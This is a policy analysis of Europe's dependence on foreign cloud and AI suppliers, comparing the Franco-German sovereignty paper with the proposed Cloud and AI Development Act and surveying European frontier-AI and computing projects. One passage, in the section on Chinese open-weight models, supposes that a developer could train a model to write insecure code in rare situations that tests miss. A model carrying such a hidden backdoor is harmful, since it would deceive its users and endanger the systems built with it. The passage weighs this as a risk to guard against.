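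Bitkom's *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026) takes this view and would reserve the highest assurance levels for clearly defined, security-critical uses. Bitkom reports that 78 percent of German companies worry about depending on a few non-European providers, but that companies generally won't accept worse performance, fewer functions or higher prices to avoid it. Almost all the global technology companies are Bitkom members, so it has a reason to oppose strict rules on origin. Its position is still less permissive than the joint paper's, because it wants clear minimum requirements alongside the flexibility and warns that vague definitions lead to inconsistent or subjective evaluations.

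Germany's BSI has already tried a flexible approach. Its C3A criteria of April 2026 are not binding, and customers select the ones that suit their use and risks, according to arc42's *C3A*, a summary for software architects. Providers can prove through an audit that they meet the criteria, so customers with different requirements can each get reliable evidence on the criteria they selected.

### The case against

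The objection is that a buyer can use flexible criteria to justify almost any choice. Even acting in good faith, an office that has used the same American service for fifteen years will find it easy to believe that infrastructure deserves 40 percent of the weight. EU law normally requires public buyers to publish their weights before bids come in, but an official who knows the market can often guess who will bid and how each bidder will score.

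CISPE would rather have no scores. It compares sovereignty to organic food, which either meets the standard or doesn't, and argues that an average of weighted averages leaves room to "hide inconvenient truths". Its members would gain from a label that American companies can't get. The comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because someone has to decide what counts as organic. Cloud services depend on chips and software from all over the world, so even CISPE's members would fail a standard that required European chips.

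CISPE's own alternative, set out in *Principles for Sovereign and Resilient Cloud Services* (2026), is more nuanced than its slogan. It proposes two badges, one for sovereignty and one for resilience, and a service can earn both. Some elements of the resilience badge could be rated by degree. In the example, Y might get the sovereignty badge and X the resilience badge. The buyer would then see what each service lacks, which is more informative than two averages of 2.83, but would still have to decide which badge matters more.

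### What would make the criteria usable

The joint paper lacks three things an official would need to apply it consistently. One is a set of published weights. These can differ by type of use, but governments should fix them before anyone knows which companies will bid. An auditor could then ask why an office had departed from them. Published weights matter more as sovereignty requirements spread to other buyers, which now include Swiss federal bodies, according to The News International. The Commission's weights are a start, although its guidance lets other buyers change the points for each answer.

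Officials also need minimum scores for each class of risk. For flood warnings, a government might require a 3 on infrastructure and a 2 on enforcement. Both X and Y would fail, but a European company with three data centers might pass. A tourist office's website might need no more than a 1 on any dimension. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act similarly has four assurance levels, and member states would assess which areas of the public sector need which level, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

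Minimum requirements can backfire if the law stops buyers from asking for more. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, estimate that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest level. They fear that the proposal would cap sovereignty requirements rather than set a minimum, and they want public bodies to be able to demand higher levels for ordinary tasks too.

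The third need is an independent assessor, because buyers who score bids and providers who score themselves both have a stake in the result. Under the proposed act, providers could assess themselves for level 1, but an independent auditing organisation would have to assess levels 2 to 4, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Eurosmart wants auditors to be accredited and to have proven competence, because so much would depend on their judgment. Auditors would also need a written version of 3.2 that applies to products, or they would disagree about X just as the two officials did.

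Audits would be a bigger burden for Y than for X, because its thirty engineers would have to do the paperwork between repairs. Bitkom suggests letting providers reuse existing certificates and earlier assessments in comparable cases. Y could then go through one audit and show the result to every town hall that asked.

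## Can Europe build the AI models it could lose?

A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have found a European model of the same standard, whereas a town hall that wants to leave Microsoft can choose European office software. Several organisations conclude that, in AI, Europe depends on others mainly for frontier models and the computing power to train them. If they are right, the joint paper and the Center do almost nothing to reduce that dependency, because requiring that customers be able to change supplier doesn't create another supplier, and a research center with no published budget can't train a frontier model.

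### The case for European frontier models

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, is one of these organisations. According to Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*, the agency warns that almost all the leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, and that Europe will become more dependent on them unless it trains its own models. The think tank CFG calls sovereign frontier research "the missing piece". Bitkom's head, Bernhard Rohleder, told DW that Europe "must develop its own powerful AI offerings" to remain competitive. Bitkom also represents American companies, so Rohleder isn't simply asking for protection for European ones.

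Their best argument comes from cyberdefence. Software contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and a model that can find them helps attackers as much as defenders. Suppose an attacker's model finds fifty flaws in a hospital's systems and the hospital's weaker model finds only forty of them. Even if the hospital repairs all forty, the attacker can use one of the other ten. Shamir therefore considers access to frontier models necessary for defence, and criticises the EU for getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations.

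On the economic side, Shamir expects European industry to lose productivity in the long term if its competitors have better models. Dependence also grows with use. If a ministry spends the next three years building American models into its work, losing access to them in 2029 will disrupt it more than losing access in June 2026 would have.

### Tasks that don't need the best model

Most work, however, isn't a contest with an attacker. A land registry in Saxony that wants to copy old handwritten entries into a database needs a model that makes few enough mistakes, and a more capable one would add little beyond that. The registry can also take an open-weight model and train it further on entries its own staff have corrected. The adapted model may well make fewer mistakes than a stronger general model that was trained on hardly any Saxon land registers.

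Shamir wants Europe to invest in frontier models but accepts much of this. OpenAI's GPT 5.5, which Shamir rates as comparable to Fable 5, stayed available throughout the June order. Many companies prefer cheap Chinese models to the leading American ones because they choose a model to suit the job. The Center's planned work on trustworthy AI suits these companies, which need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

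Both sides can be right because they have different tasks in mind. A land registry using models six months behind the best gets each improvement six months late, which is a nuisance, but a hospital defending itself with such a model is at a disadvantage every day. The reply would also be weaker if the gap grew from months to years, which Shamir thought unlikely in June. In December the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the leading American models.

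### How far behind is Mistral?

Mistral is the European developer that politicians mention most often. It runs one of the largest AI data centers in the EU, near Paris, but it hasn't kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, according to the Associated Press report by McNeil (2026), *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. This is a journalist's judgment without test scores, so it doesn't show how far behind Mistral is.

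If the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American models, and Mistral is behind the best open-weight models, then those months are a rough minimum for Mistral's gap with the Americans. Independent tests that give every model the same tasks under the same conditions would be better evidence of the gap's size. A French ministry that wants summaries of tax rulings should still try several models on its own rulings, because a model with a mediocre overall score may do this one job well.

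Money alone doesn't close such a gap. Shamir notes that Meta will invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and that its models still don't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A European latecomer with a fraction of that sum would also need better ideas.

Aleph Alpha, a German model developer, has merged with Cohere, a Canadian one. Shamir presents the merger as an example of how medium-sized powers can combine their strengths. Under the joint paper's headquarters criterion, the merged company would qualify only if its top holding company is in the EU or if the buyer accepts Canada as a trusted partner.

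### Computing power, money and electricity

The JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia superchips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip. According to Fraunhofer FIT's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* (2026), start-ups and small companies get free computing time, scientists and larger companies can also use the machine, and a separate cloud platform, JARVIS, runs models after training. Developers train a model once, over weeks or months, but running it for users takes computing power every day.

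Many users share JUPITER, including climate researchers and start-ups. They would have to wait if a laboratory used it to train a frontier model, because the laboratory would need a very large machine to itself for months.

The European Commission wants much bigger sites, and on 30 July 2026 it invited companies to bid for seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. McNeil reports that each would be roughly four times as powerful as the data centers now running in the EU, and that together they would more than double the capacity of the EU's network of 19 AI data centers. The Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, but only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). *EU launches €30B push to build 7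 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites.

American companies spend far more. At July's exchange rate, Meta's investment for 2026 comes to about €110 billion, more than three and a half times the full €30 billion for the gigafactories. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent computing capacity.

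Expensive electricity is another handicap. The Commission told the European Parliament in June that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. By a rough calculation, a site with 100,000 chips uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year if each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. At €100 per megawatt-hour, that costs about €130 million a year, against €45 million to €65 million at a third or half of the price. Over five years, the difference would be roughly a tenth of the €4.3 billion cost of building an average gigafactory. Expensive power makes European computing less competitive, but it seems a smaller obstacle than raising the money to build the sites and finding enough paying customers afterwards.

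### American chips and Chinese models

All this European computing power depends on American chips. In August the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for Europe, ordered LUMI-AI, a machine for a data center in Kajaani, Finland. Helenius (2026), in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, puts the contract at €387.8 million, including maintenance. The French company Bull will build the machine and supply its cooling and the connections between its parts, and Nokia will contribute to the network. But the processors and AI chips come from AMD and the storage system from IBM, both American companies. Bull belongs to the French state, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. It would still have no AI chips to put in its machines if Washington stopped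 their export.

Using two American chipmakers helps if one of them runs short or raises its prices, but not if an order covers both. Programmers also get used to one maker's tools. In October the operators of JUPITER announced a collaboration with Nvidia's start-up program, which offers training and developer tools. That is useful to a young company, but the more code it writes for Nvidia's chips, the more work it would need to do to move to LUMI-AI.

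After an export ban, Europe would have some years before its installed chips became hopelessly outdated, but it would struggle to replace them in that time. Other countries want the same chips. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

A downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model is safer from a cutoff than an American model rented over the internet. But China is unlikely to meet the joint paper's conditions for a trusted partner, which include respect for human rights and the rule of law. These conditions don't distinguish between a supplier that runs a service and one whose files a customer has copied, so an official could use them to reject the model that is less exposed to a cutoff.

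The copied model's developer may have trained it to avoid certain political subjects, and could have trained it to write insecure code in rare situations that ordinary tests would miss. An office can run the model offline and have people check its output. These precautions are enough for summarising meeting minutes, but not for writing power grid software. The supply of new versions is also uncertain. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

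### The European Frontier AI initiative

France, Germany and the European Commission announced a European Frontier AI initiative in November 2025. CFG expected it to become the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and to start in the first quarter of 2026. In January, 30 leading researchers supported it and its launch was planned for late March, according to *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The plans covered AI agents, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (MLex).

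The launch was delayed, and when the Franco-German Ministerial Council backed the initiative on 17 July, the partners still had to set up the legal entities that would run it. The two governments expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer.

On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It is very probably the same project under a new name, since it has the same main backers and is also a non-profit laboratory. The seven states will pool public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start of operations in the second quarter of 2027, about a year after the original launch date.

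Private partners have promised €800 million of EFAI's €1 billion over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Paperjam's *IA* reports that the seven states have not yet fixed how much each will contribute. The €1 billion would pay for about a month of the computing capacity that Anthropic rents from xAI. Public supercomputers will reduce EFAI's computing costs, but EFAI can't compete by training the same kind of model on more chips.

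SPRIND has a smaller program with a similar purpose, Next Frontier AI, which is to run for five to seven years. Germany provided €125 million for it in May, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND hopes to "leapfrog" to whatever technology comes next rather than join the current race to build large language models.

### What companies have promised

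The partnership between SAP and Mistral is the most relevant to public administration. SAP's programs handle accounts, purchasing and personnel, and a model connected to them could, for example, check an invoice against the contract before a clerk approves the payment. This work needs an accurate, well-adapted model more than a frontier one. In June, Le Hénanff praised the first uses without naming an office or giving an error rate, so she may have been describing either a small trial or a system in daily use.

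In November, Bull and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, announced a joint plan to offer AI infrastructure to organisations in regulated and strategic sectors (Kelly, 2026, *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up*). Schwarz Digits will provide its cloud service StackIT, which began as the group's internal platform in 2018 and opened to outside customers in 2022. Bull will build the machines in Angers, where it plans to double its production capacity. A bank could then run an open-weight model on French-built machines in a German-owned cloud. So far the companies have signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually leaves prices and delivery dates to later contracts.

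The largest announcement came at the Tech Creators Summit, which Macron held in Paris on 2 December. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged to work together on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes several of their projects. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, will develop European computing capacity for advanced models. ASML reportedly owns 11 percent of Mistral. BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing vehicles and simulating safety tests, and Airbus will work with Mistral on lower-emission aircraft.

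A privately funded center would also design chips for cars, aircraft, robots and defence. It aims to produce its first designs by 2028 (Kitson, 2026, *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*). Someone would then have to manufacture the chips, and the most advanced factories are mostly in Asia. Chips for cars and robots also wouldn't replace the Nvidia and AMD chips that Europeans use to train large models.

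The French presidency, which hosted the summit, estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP between 2030 and 2035, as Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) also reports. That is a little under one percent of the EU's current GDP. Kitson notes that funding and detailed plans are not final. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said the time for reports and rhetoric was over, but the companies will spend the coming months developing the projects further.

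| Effort | Members | Money | Timetable | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Seven states, the Commission and private partners | More than €1 billion at first | Operations from the second quarter of 2027 | Launched, with the states' shares still open |
| Next Frontier AI | SPRIND | €125 million | Five to seven years | Germany launched it in May |
| SAP and Mistral | The two companies | Unclear | Unclear | First uses, according to the French government |
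| Bull and Schwarz Digits | The two companies | Unclear | Unclear | Memorandum of understanding |
| Paris alliance | Eight companies | Not final | First chip designs by 2028 | Eight projects in preparation |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and German partners | Public | In use since September 2025 | Running |
| LUMI-AI | EuroHPC and six countries | €387.8 million | Second half of 2027 | Ordered |
| Gigafactories | Companies that win the bidding | €30 billion hoped for | Several years | Bidding opened in July |

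Only JUPITER and, to some extent, the SAP–Mistral partnership were already useful. Most of the rest would not help if another cutoff came this winter.

### Building a European frontier model

If a European company had a frontier model and ran it on its own machines in Europe, it could keep operating and improving both the model and the service after another order like the one in June. If Washington also stopped chip exports, the service would continue, but the company would find it harder to train the next version.

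No such model exists, so this strategy would leave nothing working today. It would probably leave nothing working in 2028 either, because EFAI has not opened yet and research rarely becomes a dependable product within a year or two.

SPRIND's plan to leapfrog current models makes sense for a latecomer. Europe can't match American spending on existing methods, and a new method might need far less computing power. But American laboratories are looking for new methods too. If EFAI published a breakthrough, Google could read the paper the same day and test the idea on far more chips. EFAI could keep its best results secret for a while, though this might put off some of the academics it wants to attract.

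If a French frontier model became very good at finding flaws in other people's software, the French government would face the same problem as the American government and might also want to restrict the model. Customers elsewhere in the EU would then depend on a decision made in Paris, as they do with a French cloud provider.

### Running open-weight models on European machines

This strategy works now and costs the least. A ministry running a downloaded model on its own servers, or on those of a European provider such as StackIT, would not have been affected in June. Its system would keep running even under a broader order against every American developer and cloud company, but the ministry would get no new versions of American models and, if the order included hardware, no new chips.

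A ministry would still need people who can install the model, test it on the ministry's work and repeat the tests whenever they change something. A large ministry can hire them but a small town can't, so a shared service such as JARVIS or the Bull and Schwarz Digits plan may be more useful to the town than another set of free model files.

The weakness is that developers can stop publishing new versions when it no longer suits them. If the leading Chinese companies stopped, European users would keep their old copies and slowly fall behind. Mistral therefore has a more realistic task than overtaking OpenAI, which is to keep publishing models that are good enough for a land registry or an invoice check. It could do this even if it were a year behind the leaders, and as long as a company under European law does it, neither Washington nor Beijing can end the supply.

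A one-year lag is too long for cyberdefence, so someone in Europe will still need access to the best models. Those will almost certainly be foreign for the next few years.

### Securing access to foreign frontier models

Shamir wants European governments to negotiate guaranteed early access to the most capable American systems, and to use data centers to build bargaining power. AI companies are short of computing capacity, as Anthropic's contract with xAI shows. If they came to depend on European sites, staff and customers, they would lose more from a cutoff and lobby harder against it. Shamir cites Nvidia, which could keep selling chips to China for a long time because China was such an important market.

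A reader commenting below Shamir's article makes the good objection that even if Europe hosted all of Anthropic's machines, the company would still have to obey Washington. The Nvidia example also supports the case against Shamir's argument, since China's importance as a market delayed the export controls but didn't prevent them.

Another cutoff like June's would therefore stop all the covered models from working unless Washington made an exception, which it refused to do for Britain. A contract with Anthropic can't override such an order, so Europeans would need a promise from the US government itself, which an administration could break or reinterpret. Kerry recalls that in February 2026, four months before the order, a White House official offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy.

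A copy of the model on a European government's own servers would be a stronger guarantee, because nobody could switch it off from abroad. But an American company would almost certainly need its government's permission to hand over its most valuable files, and it would worry about theft. Such an arrangement is imaginable for a few defence or cybersecurity agencies, but not for thousands of companies.

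Europe also has some bargaining power, chiefly through ASML. Shamir argues that the United States can't comfortably restrict access to its models while it depends on allies for parts of the chip supply chain. But this power is hard to use, because if the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, factories would eventually produce fewer of the chips Europe needs for JUPITER's successors and the gigafactories.

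Governments can combine these strategies, but they should probably fund them in order of how soon they work. Servers, staff and tested open-weight models would protect everyday administration within months. Negotiated access makes most sense for the few agencies and companies that defend critical systems, and they should also keep a weaker model ready in case that access ends. A frontier laboratory is a reasonable long-term bet at €1 billion, provided that nobody counts on it to replace an American model after the next order.

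## Will the definition become EU law?

The joint paper is not binding, so its effect depends on EU lawmakers and on what the French and German governments do themselves. In the BMDS press release, Wildberger said he wanted to win over as many member states as possible and include the subject in coming EU laws. The most suitable of these is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission had proposed two weeks earlier. But the proposal is stricter than the joint paper on several points, so copying the Franco-German criteria into it could weaken it.

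### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission presented its tech sovereignty package on 3 June 2026, after "multiple delays" (Jahangir, *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, 2026). The package has four parts (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act are proposed laws that need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The Open Source Strategy and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy are policy documents.

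Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centers by 2036, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion over seven years for open source. The Commission does not have most of this money but hopes to mobilise it.

Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that the act is meant to correct a shortage of data centers and a dependence on a few non-EU cloud providers. By the Commission's figures, EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. That is a steeper fall than EUISS found. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. A commentary in Euronews (2026) argues that this is impossible without "intrusive market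 engineering" and that the act provides it.

### Four levels instead of a definition

The Commission's proposal does not define digital sovereignty, although it defines "frontier AI" and "control". It grades the sovereignty of cloud services using four "Union assurance levels". Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* and the GLOBSEC US Foundation, a think tank, summarise what each level requires.

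| Level | What the provider must show | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider itself |
| 2 | Independence from foreign countries, including who could access or influence the service | An independent auditor |
| 3 | Ownership and control from within the EU, or from a country the Commission has approved | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Full transparency and control over the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | An independent auditor |

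The levels are cumulative, so a service that fails one requirement of level 2 can't reach level 3. The provider applies to an authority in the country where it has its main establishment. Authorities in the other member states then have 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle a dispute. Small and medium-sized companies could skip this procedure at level 1, because their own declaration would count throughout the EU. That would spare small hosting companies some of the paperwork CISPE worries about, but only for the least sensitive contracts.

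Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Each member state would also assess which public activities matter for "public order" and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. A state might choose level 3 for a police database and leave a library's events calendar at level 1. An office that had to switch services as a result would have at most twelve months, which is tight for a large database with years of custom software.

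A buyer could depart from these rules if no suitable recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The last exception could become broad, because the proposal doesn't define "disproportionate". *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, also notes that the rules don't apply to public undertakings in the utilities sector, so a city-owned water company could keep its existing cloud service.

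The Commission expects only about 10 percent of public uses to need the top two levels, 3 and 4, according to ICLE, an American law and economics think tank. It expects about 1 percent to need level 4, according to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*. Warso and Irion expect about 70 percent to stay at level 1. If these estimates are compatible, roughly a fifth would be at level 2, and foreign-controlled providers could still compete for about nine-tenths of public uses.

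ICLE warns that the 10 percent may grow and that the requirements may spread to private markets. The Commission also expects them to spread, writing in the proposal that companies in regulated industries tend to copy what public buyers require. It wants the power to make some of these companies assess their own risks. The joint paper, by contrast, sets no requirements for private purchasing.

### A small advantage for European bidders

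The proposal also includes a European preference, separate from the levels. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give some credit for "Union added value", such as European software, research or hardware. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

Suppose a city wants an AI system that sorts residents' letters. An American bid gets 4 points for added value and 90 of the 105 points for everything else, a total of 94. A European bid gets 13 and 84, a total of 97, and wins even though it scored six points lower on price and performance. The Commission wants the added-value criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive", but any criterion can decide a close contest. A losing bidder would have a good reason to ask a court what the phrase means.

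This is close to what France has wanted and to the joint paper's indicators of economic value, though unlike those indicators it includes a number. It could help a European supplier that is nearly as good as its competitors, but not one that is far behind.

### The proposal and the joint paper compared

| | Joint paper | Proposed act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All digital technology, without defence and national security | Mainly cloud services and AI systems bought by public bodies, including for defence |
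| Ownership | Top holding company in the EU or, under conditions, a partner state | EU control at levels 3 and 4, with an exception for approved countries at level 3 |
| Trusted countries | General values, with nobody named to decide | Six legal conditions and a public list kept by the Commission |
| Extraterritorial law | Limits on access that is "critical to sovereignty" | A test at level 2, with foreign control largely excluded above it |
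| Open source | An "important role" | A duty on governments to encourage its use |
| Risk | Requirements rise with risk | Four levels, with national risk assessments every two years |
| Minimum requirements | None, and strengths can offset weaknesses | Level 1 for everyone, and no offsetting within a level |

The proposal's ownership criterion is who controls the provider, while the joint paper's is where the provider has its headquarters. An Amsterdam holding company that is 60 percent owned by an American fund would meet the paper's criterion but probably fail the proposal's level 3. Amazon's separate cloud in Brandenburg would also fail level 3. The Commission writes that such special versions do not address the "core sovereignty issues", because foreign law still applies to the provider. Mondaq concludes that the large American companies can't meet the top two levels without changing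 their corporate structure.

The two texts differ most on trusted countries. The joint paper asks about a country's values and data protection, while the Commission asks mainly what the country's government can force a provider to do. To qualify for level 3, the country must have data protection that the EU recognises as adequate, and its government must have no power to

- reach non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law,
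- make a provider interrupt its service or apply sanctions that EU law doesn't accept, or
- block the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

The country must also open its cloud market and its public contracts to EU providers.

The Commission published these conditions nine days before the US order, which interrupted a service and blocked the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would therefore fail them as long as its government keeps the power to do this, whereas under the joint paper a German official could still argue that the country is a trusted partner. The conditions may be too strict to be useful. Read literally, they might also exclude Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its plans, because all three have sanctions or export control laws of their own.

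The two texts differ little on open source. The relevant article has "open source first" in its title, but it only requires governments to encourage open-source components, taking security, cost and functions into account. Neither text contains the firm obligation Fermigier wanted.

### What France and Germany could still change

Because the Commission wrote its proposal first, the joint paper can only influence amendments and the rules that follow. The paper's compensation rule is the part least worth copying, because if a strong score for European jobs could make up for foreign control, level 3 would no longer guarantee anything in particular. France has a special reason to resist this. The Commission wants a single EU framework because national ones fragment the market, so a weak level 3 could undermine France's own SecNumCloud.

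The paper would be more useful on AI, because the proposal counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but not the system itself or the model behind it. A French company could apparently earn a high rating for its cloud while offering an American model on it, since the model's origin would not affect the rating. An order like the one in June could then force the company to withdraw the model. France and Germany list artificial intelligence among Europe's critical dependencies, so they have grounds to ask for a rule that covers models.

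They may also want to limit the Commission's role in national security, which the joint paper leaves to the member states. The proposal's risk assessments cover defence, policing and national security, and the Commission could overrule a government that chose too low a level. Many governments will probably object to the Commission making the final decision on where their armies store data. The Commission also plans only 25 full-time posts for the entire act, and some of those staff would review assessments from 27 countries.

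After adoption, the Commission would have to review the criteria for the four levels at least every 18 months and could amend them unless Parliament or the member states objected. A committee of national representatives would vote on the method for the risk assessments. France and Germany could therefore promote parts of their six dimensions for years, for example by asking assessors to check exit plans.

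### From proposal to law

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, can amend them and must both approve the same text. In the Council, a law like this one normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France and Germany have about a third of the population, so they can't pass a law alone, but they could block one with two allies of moderate size.

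The Council had asked for the act in December 2025, with common criteria for sovereign cloud services. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, reports in *Europe advances digital sovereignty* (2026) that Parliament debated the package in Strasbourg on 16 June, the day before the joint paper appeared. On 11 November Euronews reported that members of Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. A week later the European Parliamentary Research Service still classed the act as legislation in progress. It is unclear how far the governments have got in the Council, but six months is early for a law of this size.

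The act would enter into force 20 days after publication and apply a year later. If Parliament and the Council agreed by the end of 2027, a fairly normal pace, it would apply from early 2029. An office that had to change its cloud service might have until early 2030 to do so. The act would therefore not help a ministry that loses a service next year.

### Where the other governments stand

The joint paper's general idea is uncontroversial. Europe.Table's *Telecoms Council* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the member states jointly defined digital sovereignty as an open, risk-based and globally cooperative approach. The Franco-German definition fits this description, which should help it win support from the member states, but it also adds little to what they had already accepted.

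Ownership rules for the top levels will be harder to agree on, for the same reasons that blocked the ownership rules in the EUCS scheme. France wants a European preference, while Wildberger would rather let suppliers compete. The two governments could both defend the joint paper but vote differently on who may run a hospital's cloud.

The thirteen D9+ governments could block the act if they all voted against it, because the remaining fourteen would be too few to pass it. That seems unlikely, since the proposal is fairly close to what one of the thirteen, the Dutch government, has asked for, apart from a time limit on the preference. The Baltic and eastern European states have more reason to hesitate, since they rely on American companies for cyberdefence. They might accept the four levels if each government could still decide which systems need the top two.

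It is also unclear whether Wildberger's appeal for allies has worked. When the Franco-German Ministerial Council met a month later, its conclusions described the position as that of "both nations" and named no other supporters.

### Trade threats and procurement treaties

Washington may object to the act whatever its legal merits. Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) reported on the day of the unveiling that the package risked further irritating the United States. The July 2025 EU-US trade agreement does not cover digital services, according to Agence Europe, so it offers the EU little protection in a dispute about them. When Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions in August 2025, Macron replied that sanctions over EU digital rules would amount to coercion and require a European response.

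A threat to cut off chip exports would be harder for Europe to resist than a tariff, because the data centers that the act is supposed to bring need American chips. France and Germany may therefore have to choose between a strict level 3 and a reliable supply of hardware for several years. Cutting off exports because Europeans wanted to depend less on American technology would also be a problem for Washington, since it would show that their concern about dependence was justified.

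The legal constraint is the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which has an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. The Commission relies on that exception to exclude foreign-controlled providers, so the proposal ties levels 2 to 4 to "public order" rather than to sovereignty in general. The added-value points must also stay secondary, because helping European industry grow isn't a matter of public order.

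The exception gets harder to defend as governments apply it to more contracts. A government can plausibly argue that foreign access to police files endangers public order, but it can hardly say the same of a list of library events. Warso and Irion criticise the public order test because it leaves so many ordinary activities at the lowest level, and they expect the act to preserve the status quo. They may be right about the effect, but a broader exclusion would be easier to challenge under the procurement agreement. The joint paper defers to trade agreements, which is compatible with the Commission's approach as long as the exception holds.

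### The Forum for the Future

The two governments can publish lists or change what they buy without waiting for the EU. They assigned part of this work to the relaunched Franco-German Forum for the Future, which is based on an article of the Treaty of Aachen. They had decided in August 2025 to redirect the forum towards digital policy.

The Forum's catalogue of sovereign products is for buyers of digital technology. To compile it, the Forum will have to decide cases that the joint paper leaves open, such as whether a French cloud that uses Google's technology belongs on the list. The act would also create a public register of recognised cloud services, but probably not before 2029. A good catalogue could help buyers until then, and it could include products that the register would not cover, such as office software.

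BMDS describes the Forum's other task, the assessment of dependencies, in two ways. Its press release refers to Europe's critical dependencies in general, but its page about the Forum describes a method for measuring "the economic impact of digital dependencies on businesses". The second version is much narrower. A company could use such a method to estimate what a price increase for its cloud service would cost, but the results wouldn't show which public services would stop if the supplier disappeared. The ministries planned a first event on this subject for 18 June, with both ministers taking part.

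There was no public sign of a catalogue or a finished method by early December, and neither task has a published deadline.

### Commitments and purchases since June

In July the Franco-German Ministerial Council promised that the two countries would work together in the EU negotiations on the package. It described digital sovereignty as the capacity to act independently while preserving open markets and cooperation with trusted partners. This description is closer to Wildberger's position than to Macron's, and it doesn't mention the headquarters criterion.

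The ministers also wanted better conditions for data centers, faster adoption of AI in small and medium-sized companies, and a list of flagship uses of industrial AI. But in the digital section, they did not commit to buying European products or applying the six dimensions to their own contracts.

Both governments buy some European technology, including Germany's two large cloud contracts and France's replacement for Palantir. But the German contracts came before the joint paper, and the French decision doesn't seem to depend on it. A tender that uses the criteria would be a fair test of the paper's influence on purchasing, but neither government has announced one.

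BMDS and the BSI have also developed a separate catalogue of requirements for Germany's sovereign cloud tender. In *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, the July paper published by the Bundesbank, Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus suggest using the catalogue for an EU-wide agreement through which every public institution could buy from a few European cloud providers. They list a sound legal basis for buying only European cloud services among the things that still have to be created, so German buyers who want to exclude foreign bidders may face legal obstacles that the joint paper can't remove.

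The three also propose a similar agreement with two or three American providers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rate its effect on digital sovereignty at 4 and that of the European agreement at 5. One of the three is Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president. Her support for both agreements suggests that Germany will keep buying from American companies, whatever happens to the definition in Brussels.
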